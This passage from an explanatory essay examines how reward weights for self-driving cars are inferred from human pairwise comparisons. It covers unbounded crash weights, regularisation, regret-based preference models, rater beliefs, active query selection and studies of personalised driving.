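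The inferred weights also depend on which pairs are compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected option is obviously bad, a reward model may learn only coarse distinctions. A driving dataset that always pairs a good drive with a terrible one could leave the exchange rate between a minute of travel time and a harsh brake almost undetermined.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly only if the odds multiply. For example, if raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. They also show that when the odds don't multiply, fitting produces the closest Bradley–Terry model, with pairs that appear more often in the data having more influence on the result.

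Suppose passengers would accept a one-minute delay to avoid one harsh brake but an eight-minute delay to avoid four, because discomfort builds up. No fixed weight per brake can match both. The fitted weight will equal about one minute of delay per brake if most pairs of clips differ by one brake, and closer to two minutes if most differ by four. A designer can therefore double the exchange rate between braking and delay by choosing different clips, without noticing.

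Pukdee and colleagues also show that learning is slower when few comparisons link different parts of the data. If raters never compare town drives with motorway drives, learning a separate score for each drive leaves the two groups on unrelated scales. Using the same weights for both groups can put them on one scale, but this assumes that a harsh brake is equally bad in both places.

### A crash weight with no upper limit

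Suppose 50 raters watch two clips. In one, the car arrives two minutes earlier but hits another vehicle. In the other, it arrives later without a crash. All 50 prefer the second clip. If a minute has a weight of 1 and a crash has a weight of c, the safe clip's reward is higher by c − 2. The table shows how probable the 50 answers are for different values of c.

| Crash weight | Probability that all 50 choose the safe clip |
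|---|---|
| 2 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 99.9999% |

Raising c always makes the answers more probable, so there is no best value. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) describes the same problem in sport. If player A beats player B five times out of five, the best-fitting difference in ability is infinite.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large values so that the fit has a finite answer. Glickman's method adds a small number δ of imaginary wins and the same number of imaginary losses to each pair. An analyst can choose δ by deciding how sure to be that a player who has won a single game would win the next. Applied to the crash clips, the method gives a lead of log((n + δ)/δ) when n raters all agree, and therefore these crash weights:

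| Confidence after one answer | δ | c with 50 raters | c with 5,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 0.125 | 8.0 | 12.6 |
| 99% | 0.0102 | 10.5 | 15.1 |

A crash now counts as between 7 and 15 minutes of delay, depending on δ and the number of raters, neither of which reflects how bad a crash is. If a hard manoeuvre also has a weight of 1, overtaking the slow lorry gains 1 before accounting for crash risk, so with c = 10.5 the car would overtake at any added risk below 9.5%. More data of the same kind hardly helps, since a hundred times as many raters would add only 4.6 to c.

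Glickman also suggests tuning the penalty by checking which setting best predicts held-back answers. This works for baseball teams, which all lose sometimes, but it cannot determine the crash weight, because c = 20 and c = 1.5 million both predict that almost everyone will choose the safe clip. Christiano and colleagues used a similar check, adjusting their regularisation to keep the error on held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the answers used for fitting.

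A few careless answers would make the weight finite, but just as arbitrary. If one rater in 1,000 presses the wrong button, the safe clip's fitted lead is log(999), or 6.9, which makes c = 8.9. If one in 100 does, c falls to 6.6, so the crash weight depends on how often raters slip. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Then 5% of raters should choose the crash by accident, and any smaller share is again consistent with an infinite weight.

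The clips therefore show that a crash is worse than a two-minute delay, but not how much worse. The regulariser determines the exchange rate between them. It can also make the result depend on the choice of units again. A penalty on squared weights is smaller for a weight per second than for the equivalent weight per minute, because the number is sixty times smaller.

DPO has the same problem. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that both DPO and ordinary reward fitting treat each recorded preference as certain, and that only an infinite gap in reward produces certainty. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method that Azar and colleagues developed, aims for a finite gap instead. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it minimises

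(β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))] − 1/2)²

where A is the preferred option and β is a constant that the designer chooses. When everyone prefers A, the loss is smallest at a gap of 1/(2β). This prevents the gap from growing without limit, but the target is the same for every unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a smooth ride to a rough one and everyone prefers a safe ride to a crash, IPO aims for equal gaps.

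*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a different penalty and proves that it also gives a finite optimum. Such methods can make training more stable, but the size of the gap still depends on a setting the designer chose for that purpose.

Near-unanimous answers about crashes can disturb the inferred trade-off between two safe rides. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferences for two pairs among three options determine the preference for the third pair. If 98% of raters prefer a gentle ride to a crash and 98.01% prefer a brisk ride to the same crash, the model predicts a nearly even split between brisk and gentle. If the second figure is 99.99% instead, the model predicts that 99.5% will choose the brisk ride over the gentle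 one. (The paper prints 96% for this case, but its formula gives 99.5%.) A difference of about two raters in a hundred, which might come from a few slips, therefore changes the prediction from a tie to near-certainty. Asking raters to compare the brisk and gentle rides directly would largely prevent this.

### Comparing stated risks

To find out how bad a crash is, researchers need pairs in which some people choose the option that might lead to one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show why with a small example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action always scores 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning r points or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if r is 11 and worse if r is 9. But a person who compares only the outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether r is 9 or 11, so her answers cannot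 show which action to take.

Having raters compare the actions with their probabilities stated solves this, as in the earlier choice between overtaking the lorry and staying behind it. If raters split evenly when a caption gives the added crash risk as one in a million, then 1 − c/1,000,000 = 0, so the crash weight c is one million. The software fits this weight like the others, with crash probability as the attribute.

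This works only if people respond to the stated probabilities correctly. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people give too much weight to small stated chances of losing money. On their curve, a tenfold increase in a very small risk feels like roughly a fivefold increase. If we extend the curve to one in a million, far below anything they tested, the risk counts about 70 times as much as it should. The crash weight inferred from that even split would be about 70 times too high.

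People who learn about risks by watching tend to make the opposite error. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who sampled gambles for themselves chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. One reason is that small samples often contain no rare outcomes. A rater who watched 1,000 overtaking manoeuvres, each with a one in a million crash risk, would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no crash. So the car may end up too cautious if raters see clips with captions and too bold if the captions are left out.

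Adding up such tiny risks can make them easier to judge. A person who overtakes twice a day for 40 years, at a risk of one in a million each time, has about a 3% chance of at least one crash and saves about 40 days of driving. But people in choice surveys also tend to pick the safer option whatever the size of the difference, and adding up the risks doesn't correct for that.

Somebody also has to supply the probability in the caption. If it comes from a simulator that underestimates the crash risk of overtaking by a factor of ten, the raters will be judging a much safer manoeuvre than the one the car performs.

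### When raters disagree

The examples so far treat raters as one person who answers with some noise. Now suppose that 60% of passengers gain 1 from a brisk ride over a gentle one, while the other 40% lose 3 because it makes them ill. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the brisk ride is worse overall. But if everyone picks the ride that suits them, 60% pick the brisk ride, and the fitted reward scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

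The answers would be the same if the 40% lost only 0.5 each, but the average effect would then be +0.4. No fitting method can tell these two cases apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which option has the higher average utility when the data omit something that affects people's choices, such as who gave each answer.

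Mistakes in passengers' answers can help show how much they care, because people with strong preferences make fewer of them. If each passenger answers with the noise of the Bradley–Terry model, those who gain 1 from the brisk ride choose it 73% of the time, while those who lose 3 choose it only 5% of the time. Overall, the brisk ride gets 46% of the choices and loses. But this assumes that strength of feeling affects the error rate in the same way for everyone, which would not hold for a careless rater with strong feelings.

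Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out how the standard method combines conflicting answers. If raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an option to each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot.

The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are only two options, but it may not when there are three. If 60% of passengers rank the rides brisk, gentle, very slow, and the other 40% rank them gentle, very slow, brisk, the gentle ride gets the highest Borda count even though a majority prefers the brisk one.

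| Ride | Preferred to brisk | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to very slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Very slow | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle ride now wins, although a majority still prefers the brisk one. Adding the very slow ride changed what the car learns to do, even though nobody prefers that ride to the gentle one. The result happens to suit the passengers who feel ill, but a designer could just as easily add a clip that helps those who prefer the brisk ride.

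Raters can exploit this rule too. If the 60% who like brisk rides falsely claim to prefer the very slow ride to the gentle one, the gentle ride's average falls to 40% and the brisk ride wins. A rater who works for a car company has no obvious reason to do this, but a customer whose answers affect her own future rides might have one.

*Distributional preference learning*, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, fits a range of possible utilities to each option instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

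P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve warns the designer that people may disagree about an option. The policy can then be cautious and choose options whose utility is high even near the bottom of their range.

A test of the method used chatbot data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts written to trick chatbots. A cautious version of the new method reduced this to 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without the cautious rule, the new models still estimated a range of utilities but did worse than the ordinary one, at 31% and 32%.

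A cautious rule would favour the gentle ride if the fit recognised that passengers disagreed about the brisk one. It would do so whether the minority lost 3 or 0.5, because the comparisons would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. Numerical ratings would reveal the average if everyone used the same scale, but this means asking people for numbers again. A car that learns only from its own passenger avoids the disagreement about comfort, but not the disagreement about crash risk, because other road users share that risk.

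*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far the average utility of a learned policy can fall below the best available. For the standard method of fitting a reward and then maximising it, the shortfall has no limit if the pairs are not independent random draws. Designers often choose pairs deliberately. Christiano and colleagues, for example, showed people the clips on which several copies of their reward model disagreed most. This can save the raters' time, but the pairs are then no longer independent random draws, so a limit on the shortfall is not guaranteed.

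A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that does well in comparisons against every other policy. The paper proves that the method's guarantee is the best possible, but the policy's average utility may still be smaller than the best available by a factor of about β/2, where β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. With β = 10, that is a factor of five.

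### Different rewards behind the same choices

Comparisons from even a single consistent rater can leave the reward undetermined. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that the usual model, in which people compare two clips by the total reward in each, is not identifiable in general.

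One of their proofs applies directly to the weight on time. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the constant. But the constant can change the best policy. A car that loses 1 point per second will head for its destination, while one that gains 1 point per second will circle the block for as long as it can. Comparisons between ten-second clips cannot be used to tell these two rewards apart.

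Raters can still express a preference for progress, such as metres covered in those ten seconds, but the designer then has to convert metres into minutes or compare whole journeys of different lengths. The problem also affects the parked-car test from the audit, because an arbitrary constant in every step of a learned reward can make staying parked for longer score better or worse for no reason that the raters gave. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically badly in their tasks until they fixed this problem.

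The summed-reward model also fails to recover the discount factor when clips last only one step, because such clips contain no later rewards. It can also fail when raters never make mistakes, as in the example with r at 9 or 11. As in the passenger example, noise in the raters' choices reveals how strong their preferences are, and without it comparisons give only the order of those preferences.

### Judging decisions by regret

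The identifiability proofs assume that people judge clips by summed reward, but real people may not. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car starts on course for the wall but only scrapes it. Suppose a scrape scores −1 and a crash −100. The first clip scores 0 because it contains no damage, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer it, although most would surely prefer the second.

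Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the car's decisions fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

where V is the highest return the car can still earn from a given situation. The first clip starts safely, with V = 0, and ends with V = −100, because the crash is now unavoidable. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts with V = −1, because a scrape is the best the car can manage, and ends with V = 0. Its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The regret model puts these values into the same logistic formula and prefers the clip with less regret.

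The regret model is provably identifiable, even when raters make no mistakes. It would also help with rare crashes, because when outcomes are uncertain, regret depends on the quality of the decision rather than on luck. A reckless overtaking manoeuvre therefore has high regret even if nothing happens, and a rater who judged by regret could mark it down without seeing a crash. She would still need to recognise that it was reckless, which is hard if the choice is between a risk of one in a million and one in 100,000.

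Knox and colleagues tested the model on people using a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and each move has a small cost. Participants learned these values, practised, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

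Each model's score is its average −log P, where P is the probability it gave the actual answer, so lower is better. Guessing at random scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. The regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. With small samples of answers, learning with the regret model also more often produced a policy close to the best one, although both models did well with large samples.

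This is decent evidence that people look beyond the clip itself, but we can learn little from it about crash weights. Everyone in the study had learned the same prices, so their answers didn't show how bad they themselves considered a collision. The researchers also removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That is a sensible attention check, but in the remaining answers people always prefer avoiding the collision. The same pattern makes the crash weight unbounded when it is inferred from clips of real traffic.

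If people do judge by regret, software that assumes summed reward will misinterpret their answers. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines this mistake. The software learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than a reward. When a car brakes hard because a child has run into the road, braking is the best action, so its regret is zero and the fitted score contains no penalty for the discomfort. In another situation, the same braking might have a large penalty. An engineer who treated these scores as the weight on harsh braking would get a different weight in each situation.

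The regret model assumes that the car will drive as well as possible after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using the example of a short route along a cliff edge and a longer one well away from it. A rater who believes the car is an expert driver will prefer the short route. If the trained car is less skilful than she believed, it may follow her preference and drive off the cliff.

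Dandekar and colleagues replace V with the return the rater expects, given how well she thinks the car drives. In a study with human raters, they changed the raters' preferences by changing what the raters believed about the system's ability. Their simulations showed that it is often better for raters not to assume perfect driving. A fitted weight on risk may therefore reflect the rater's confidence in the car as well as her dislike of crashes. Two companies could show the same clips to the same people, describe the car differently, and get different exchange rates between time and safety.

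## Driving experiments with individual passengers' preferences

An experiment could test whether comparisons give people a better car than written weights do. Each participant would write down weights for speed, comfort and safety, and also compare pairs of drives. The researchers would build one car from the written weights and another from the comparisons, and the participant would ride in both without knowing which was which. Researchers have fitted driving rewards to individual people since 2017, but they have mostly compared one way of learning weights with another.

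### Choosing the next pair

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues started this line of work with *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They argue that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or to say how much reward it deserves, so they asked people to compare simulated drives instead. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh contrasts asking people to rate a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 with asking whether it is more or less safe than another.

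Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so the choice of pairs matters. In active learning, a program uses the earlier answers to choose the next pair. It keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, updates these probabilities with the logistic model after each answer, and looks for the pair whose answer should rule out the most sets of weights.

Suppose a minute has a weight of 1, and the weight b on a hard brake is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. If the quick drive saves ten minutes but adds one hard brake, we would expect the passenger to take it whatever the value of b, so the program learns almost nothing from her answer. It learns more by asking about a quick drive that saves two minutes with the same hard brake, because we would expect her to take it if b is 0.5 or 1.5 and refuse it if b is 2.5 or 3.5.

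| b | Chance she chooses the quick drive | Probability before | Probability after she chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 25% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 62% | 25% | 31% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| 3.5 | 18% | 25% | 9% |

The lower values are now more likely, so the next quick drive should save only about a minute and a half.

Sadigh and colleagues chose the pair that removes the most volume from the set of possible weights. One common version of this rule calculates the average chance of each answer, using the current probabilities of the weights, and scores the pair by the smaller average. The two-minute pair scores 0.5, the highest possible, and the ten-minute pair scores about 0.0006. In simulations, Sadigh and colleagues found the intended reward faster with their method than with methods that did not choose pairs actively or did not construct new pairs.

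The rule is flawed because two identical drives also score 0.5. Whatever b is, the passenger can only guess between them, so her answer doesn't change the probabilities. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, notes that volume removal often produces pairs of very similar trajectories. One alternative it offers is information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the passenger's weights. This gives 0 bits for identical drives and 0.18 bits for the two-minute pair. Finding the right one of four values takes 2 bits, or about eleven answers at 0.18 bits each, which helps explain why these experiments involve so many questions.

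According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*, early versions of the program could take up to three minutes to produce each question, and producing questions in batches made the process 15 to 50 times faster. At three minutes each, producing 150 questions one by one would take seven and a half hours.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a test in which ten people each answered 150 driving questions, in batches of ten, to learn a reward with four attributes. About 70 answers were enough to produce driving the researchers considered safe and sensible. However, they had told everyone to aim for safe and efficient driving, which may have made the answers more alike than people's own tastes. The test also had no car with hand-set weights for comparison.

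### Asking why a person chose

Suppose a passenger prefers a drive that brakes less and also keeps further away from other cars. Her choice doesn't show which difference mattered to her. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues, adds a second question: which attribute was most responsible for the choice? In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a person is more likely to name an attribute the more it contributes to the difference in return. One way to write this is

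P(she names attribute i) is proportional to exp(β × |wᵢ × dᵢ|)

where wᵢ is the attribute's weight, dᵢ is the difference between the drives in that attribute, and β measures how reliably she answers. If braking accounts for 2 points of the difference, the gap for 1, and β is 1, she names braking 73% of the time.

Ten students tested the method on a reward with seven attributes, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the follow-up question, and the program fitted a reward to each set. The students then chose between the two resulting drives in ten new situations. They picked the drive learned with the follow-up question in 74 of 100 choices, but each student made ten of those choices, so they are not independent evidence.

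The follow-up question may not account for all of the improvement. In a pilot study, people also compared drives more consistently when they had to explain their choice, with an average β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. At these values, they would choose the better drive 94% of the time instead of 69% when it leads by half a point. The researchers suggest that the pairs may have been easier to judge, because their program picked pairs that differed in only a few attributes when it was going to ask why.

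Both cars used learned weights, so the study does not test hand-set ones. But people who name the responsible attribute are saying what matters to them, and adding this information to their comparisons produced drives they liked better. The question also avoids the range problem that affects general statements of importance, because it is about two particular drives.

The comparisons could not measure how bad the students considered a crash. The researchers built about 7,000 pairs from 19 reward functions they considered plausible, and discarded functions that, for example, encouraged the car to crash. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the car's safety depended largely on their judgement.

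### Differences that the attributes miss

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, by Katz, Maleki and colleagues, reports that participants in the 2017 study ended up with similar reward functions, and that the best trajectories under those functions were almost indistinguishable. Either people agree about how a car should drive, or the attributes were too crude to show how they differ.

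Katz and colleagues tested this with 15 licensed drivers, who chose how a car should respond when another car changed lanes. The reward had four hand-written attributes: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A small neural network learned a fifth attribute separately from each driver's answers. Each driver answered 100 questions chosen by active learning and then 75 standard test questions.

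The learned attribute improved the accuracy of the predicted test answers by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 people. With only the four hand-written attributes, the best trajectory was almost the same for everyone except one person, who had often chosen drives that went backwards. When the learned attribute was added, the trajectories varied between people. Since the predictions also improved on questions the network had not seen, at least some of this variation reflects real differences between people.

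One person's learned attribute favoured driving to the left of the other car. At first the network could not distinguish being in front of the other car from being behind it, because it received only the distance between them. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the network learned that this person preferred to be in front.

The study also shows that the pair of drives with the highest calculated information gain can be a poor question to ask a passenger. In one such pair, the car repeatedly crashed into the other vehicle in one drive, and left the road and reversed in the other. The researchers instead had the program pick two likely sets of weights that differed from each other, and showed the best drive under each.

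Like the richer-question study, this one compared two learned rewards. It measured how well each reward predicted people's answers, so the results do not show which car people would rather ride in. The collision attribute measures how close the cars come, so its weight determines how much room the car leaves when passing. A designer cannot use that weight to work out how many minutes of delay a crash is worth.

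### Copying the passenger's own driving

Designers can record how a person drives and fit weights that explain it, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. This avoids setting weights by hand or asking for comparisons, but using the fitted weights in that person's car assumes that they want it to drive as they do.

In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) describes a test of this assumption with 15 students. They first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers on parts of the route in four cars: one replayed their own driving, one replayed another participant's, one was aggressive and one was defensive. The researchers changed the scenery and the task order and smoothed out steering quirks so that participants would not recognise their own driving. Participants rated each car on seven-point scales for comfort,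 safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and mistakenly thought the style they preferred was theirs. For example, a passenger who follows other cars at 1.5 seconds when she drives might want a self-driving car to leave 2 seconds. Fitting weights to her driving would produce too small a gap, and asking her in words might not help, because she might sincerely answer that the car should drive as she does.

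This supports letting people experience a drive before they judge it. The participants gave numerical ratings, however, so it is not evidence for comparisons in particular. The simulator also did not move, so people could see an abrupt lane change but not feel it.

A designer can start with a recorded demonstration and correct it with comparisons. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combined the two in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Stanford News reports that about 80% of people preferred the resulting behaviour to that of a robot trained on demonstrations alone. Participants were training a robot arm, so the figure may not apply to cars. Some had trouble with questions in which both options looked the same, which is expected when volume removal is used to choose the questions.

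Basu also examined whether preferences change during a drive. For example, a passenger who has just let one car merge may be less willing to let in the next. The researchers asked linked questions about such sequences and fitted two sets of weights for each person, but the two sets did not differ significantly for individuals. Across people, the weights on lane position and distance from the road's edge varied widely, while those on speed and collision avoidance were very similar. Carmakers may therefore need to personalise lane position more than the trade-off between speed and safety, although the attributes may again have been too crude to show a difference.

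Most participants gave high ratings to drives based on their learned weights, low ratings to drives based on altered versions of those weights, and the lowest ratings to a drive based on random weights. The learned weights therefore captured something about what people liked. But an engineer would not choose weights at random, and beating random weights is much easier than beating weights somebody has tuned.

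### How good the rater thinks the car is

In all of these studies, the researchers treat a person's answers as evidence of her preferences. Dandekar and colleagues found in their experiment with human raters that a person's answers also depend on how well she thinks the car drives.

They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group first watched a video of a car that obeyed the law and overtook safely, another watched a car that drifted across lanes and crashed into obstacles, and the third watched no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips from the CARLA simulator. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route, once quickly and once more cautiously. The quick drive would be dangerous if the car performed it badly.

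People who had seen the unsafe car favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe one (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who saw the unsafe car leans further towards caution than a randomly chosen person who saw the safe one about 66% of the time. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

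Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of these to equalise the groups, leaving 138. They analysed only the answers that participants gave with the highest confidence. The introductory video could have changed participants' confidence as well as their preferences. If so, this filter would have kept different kinds of answers in each group.

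A rater can reasonably expect a car with poor control to drive badly, but accurate expectations do not always lead to better training. In a grid-world simulation, the researchers used simulated raters' answers to train an agent to move near a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, answers from raters who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed perfect control. When it moved at random only 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control produced the higher average return, 3.11 compared with 1.47 for raters who knew the true rate.

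Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the car's current driving before they answer. Carefully selected clips could lead raters to accept risks the car cannot handle. For personalised cars, this also means a passenger's learned weights can go out of date when the car's driving improves, even if her tastes stay the same.

### Weights that a passenger can adjust

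Collecting new comparisons helps little if the car then needs weeks of retraining. A policy that takes the weights as an input avoids that retraining, as with the lorry whose operator could change the weights on wages and energy. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained such a policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Copies of the policy drove among each other, each with its own randomly drawn reward weights, so the policy learned to drive both cautiously and aggressively. Hendrik Surmann and colleagues (2025) did something similar in CARLA with a camera-based policy that accepts weights for efficiency, comfort, speed and aggressiveness.

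A passenger could set a "comfort" dial herself, but she would not know what a setting of 0.7 meant until she had felt the ride. A program can find her best setting by asking her to compare rides. Suppose there is one dial, and she likes the ride more as the setting rises to some best value and less as it rises further. If she prefers the ride at 0.4 to the ride at 0.6, the best setting must be below 0.6. By choosing the settings carefully, the program can discard about 38% of the remaining range with each answer, so ten error-free answers narrow the range to less than 1% of its original width. With several dials and imperfect answers, engineers can use Bayesian optimisation, which predicts how much she will like untried settings and tests the most promising ones.

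This search uses the weights only to control the car. It does not assume that the passenger's own preferences are a weighted sum, so it can find a good setting even if no weights describe them. It is still limited to compromises that some setting of the weights produces.

### Simulated passengers with known preferences

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared learned weights with the controller's equal starting weights, using only simulated passengers. A formula calculates each passenger's mood throughout the drive. Alice cares only about speed. Bob likes speed but dislikes acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey likes speed, but her mood drops to −1,000 if her sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The researchers gave each passenger low, medium and high susceptibility to sickness, making nine cases.

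The car began with weights of one third each on speed, sickness and acceleration. After every eight drives of up to a minute, a program compared drives by the passenger's average mood and updated the weights. After 256 drives, the researchers tested the initial and final weights in the same four traffic situations. Here are the averages for three of the nine cases.

| Passenger | Speed (m/s) | Sickness | Mood |
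|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, low susceptibility | 17.34 → 18.81 | 0.244 → 0.388 | 17.3 → 18.8 |
| Bob, medium | 18.41 → 17.17 | 0.449 → 0.365 | 15.8 → 15.1 |
| Zoey, high | 18.64 → 18.89 | 0.559 → 0.647 | 0.7 → −33.3 |

Average mood improved in seven of the nine cases, but the improvement was uneven. At low and again at medium susceptibility, Alice's mood rose in only one of the four test drives, though by enough to raise the average.

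Zoey's result at high susceptibility was much worse. In one of her four test drives, her sickness stayed at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds, which brought her average mood for that drive down to −135. Learning had reduced the weight on sickness from 0.33 to 0.06. A likely reason is that comparisons record only which drive was better, not by how much. When a drive loses to one that scores 0.7, the recorded result is the same whether the losing drive scored 0.69 or −135. A fixed limit on sickness would suit Zoey better than any weight.

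Because the researchers wrote the formulas, they could also check the learned weights against them. Bob's formula penalises sickness heavily, but at high susceptibility his learned weight on sickness was only 0.03, compared with 0.42 on acceleration. Acceleration causes sickness, so a weight on either can explain many of the same choices. The controller with all three attributes gave the best average mood in only one of the nine cases, while the versions without sickness and without acceleration were each best in four. The program's rule for choosing pairs may have contributed because, as described earlier, it gives top scores to nearly identical drives.

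The weight on collision risk stayed fixed, to separate it from the passenger's tastes. But for Alice at medium susceptibility, the weight on speed rose from 0.33 to 0.98, so relative to speed, collision risk counted for about a third as much as before. A separate safety program overrode the planner when it predicted a collision or a departure from the road, and it intervened in 1.6% of time steps during learning.

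None of the 3,492 simulated drives ended in a collision, but together they covered at most about 3,800 km, too little to rule out an average of one crash every 1,300 km. The overrides and the planner's emergency fallback could also be rough, with sideways acceleration reaching 11.7 m/s², more than five times the limit set for normal driving.

### The missing comparison

The table shows what the researchers compared the learned weights with in the main experiments on fitting rewards.

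| Study | Passengers | Answers per passenger | Alternative to the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* | 10 people | 150 | None |
| *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* | 10 people | 20 per method | Weights learned without asking why |
| Katz and colleagues | 15 people | 100, plus 75 for testing | Learned weights on four hand-written attributes |
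| Mo and colleagues | 9 simulated cases | Up to 256 | Equal weights |

None of the experiments with people in this table tested weights that a person had written. The equal weights in the simulated study come closest, but they were an untuned, neutral starting point. In the study of 30 reward designers, participants did write numeric rewards, but they did not compare drives.

A fair test could have participants set one version of the written weights by swing weighting and another by trial and error in a simulator, spending as long on each as they spent on comparisons. If 74% of people preferred the car that learned from comparisons, researchers would need about 30 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If only 60% preferred it, they would need about 200 for the same chance.

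Even the larger test would settle only the trade-offs that people can feel or see during a ride. If 200 people each rode for an hour at 50 km/h, the cars would cover 10,000 km, which is too little to distinguish a car that crashes once every 100,000 km from one that crashes once every ten million.

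## Human-rated driving datasets and the planners trained on them

The experiments on individual passengers produced at most a few thousand answers each, which is too few to train a large planner. Companies have since asked groups of raters to judge the same driving scenes and published the results. Researchers can use these datasets to test whether written rules predict what the raters prefer, and whether planners improve when trained on the ratings.

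### The Reasonable Crowd

In 2021 Helou and colleagues at Motional, a self-driving car company, released a dataset called the Reasonable Crowd. It covers 92 traffic scenarios, each with several trajectories the car could have followed. Annotators looked at the trajectories in pairs and said which they preferred. Chang and colleagues, who used the dataset to test their *ScenicRules* benchmark, describe one scenario with 11 trajectories. Eight annotators preferred the first trajectory to the second, and two preferred the second.

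Helou and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to turn split votes into one answer per pair, taking the higher-scoring trajectory as the crowd's preference. The median annotator agreed with that preference on roughly 84% of pairs.

Fitting one model to all the votes helps when only about ten people judge each pair. If 60% of people would choose trajectory A, ten randomly chosen annotators will give B a majority 17% of the time and tie another 20% of the time. But a model with one score per trajectory always produces a consistent ranking, so its results would not show if most annotators preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

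### A written order of priorities

Chang and colleagues asked how often a rulebook, a set of driving rules with an order of priority, would pick the same trajectory as the crowd. They sorted their rules into groups and ranked five of the groups. Rules that directly affect people's safety, such as avoiding collisions, came first. Next came keeping to the proper parts of the road, then leaving enough clearance, then behaving predictably, and finally taking precautions against foreseeable risks. A lower group mattered only if the higher ones did not decide between the two trajectories.

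They compared this rulebook with models that Helou and colleagues had fitted to the crowd's answers. These included a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and logistic regression, the usual way to fit a weighted sum to comparisons.

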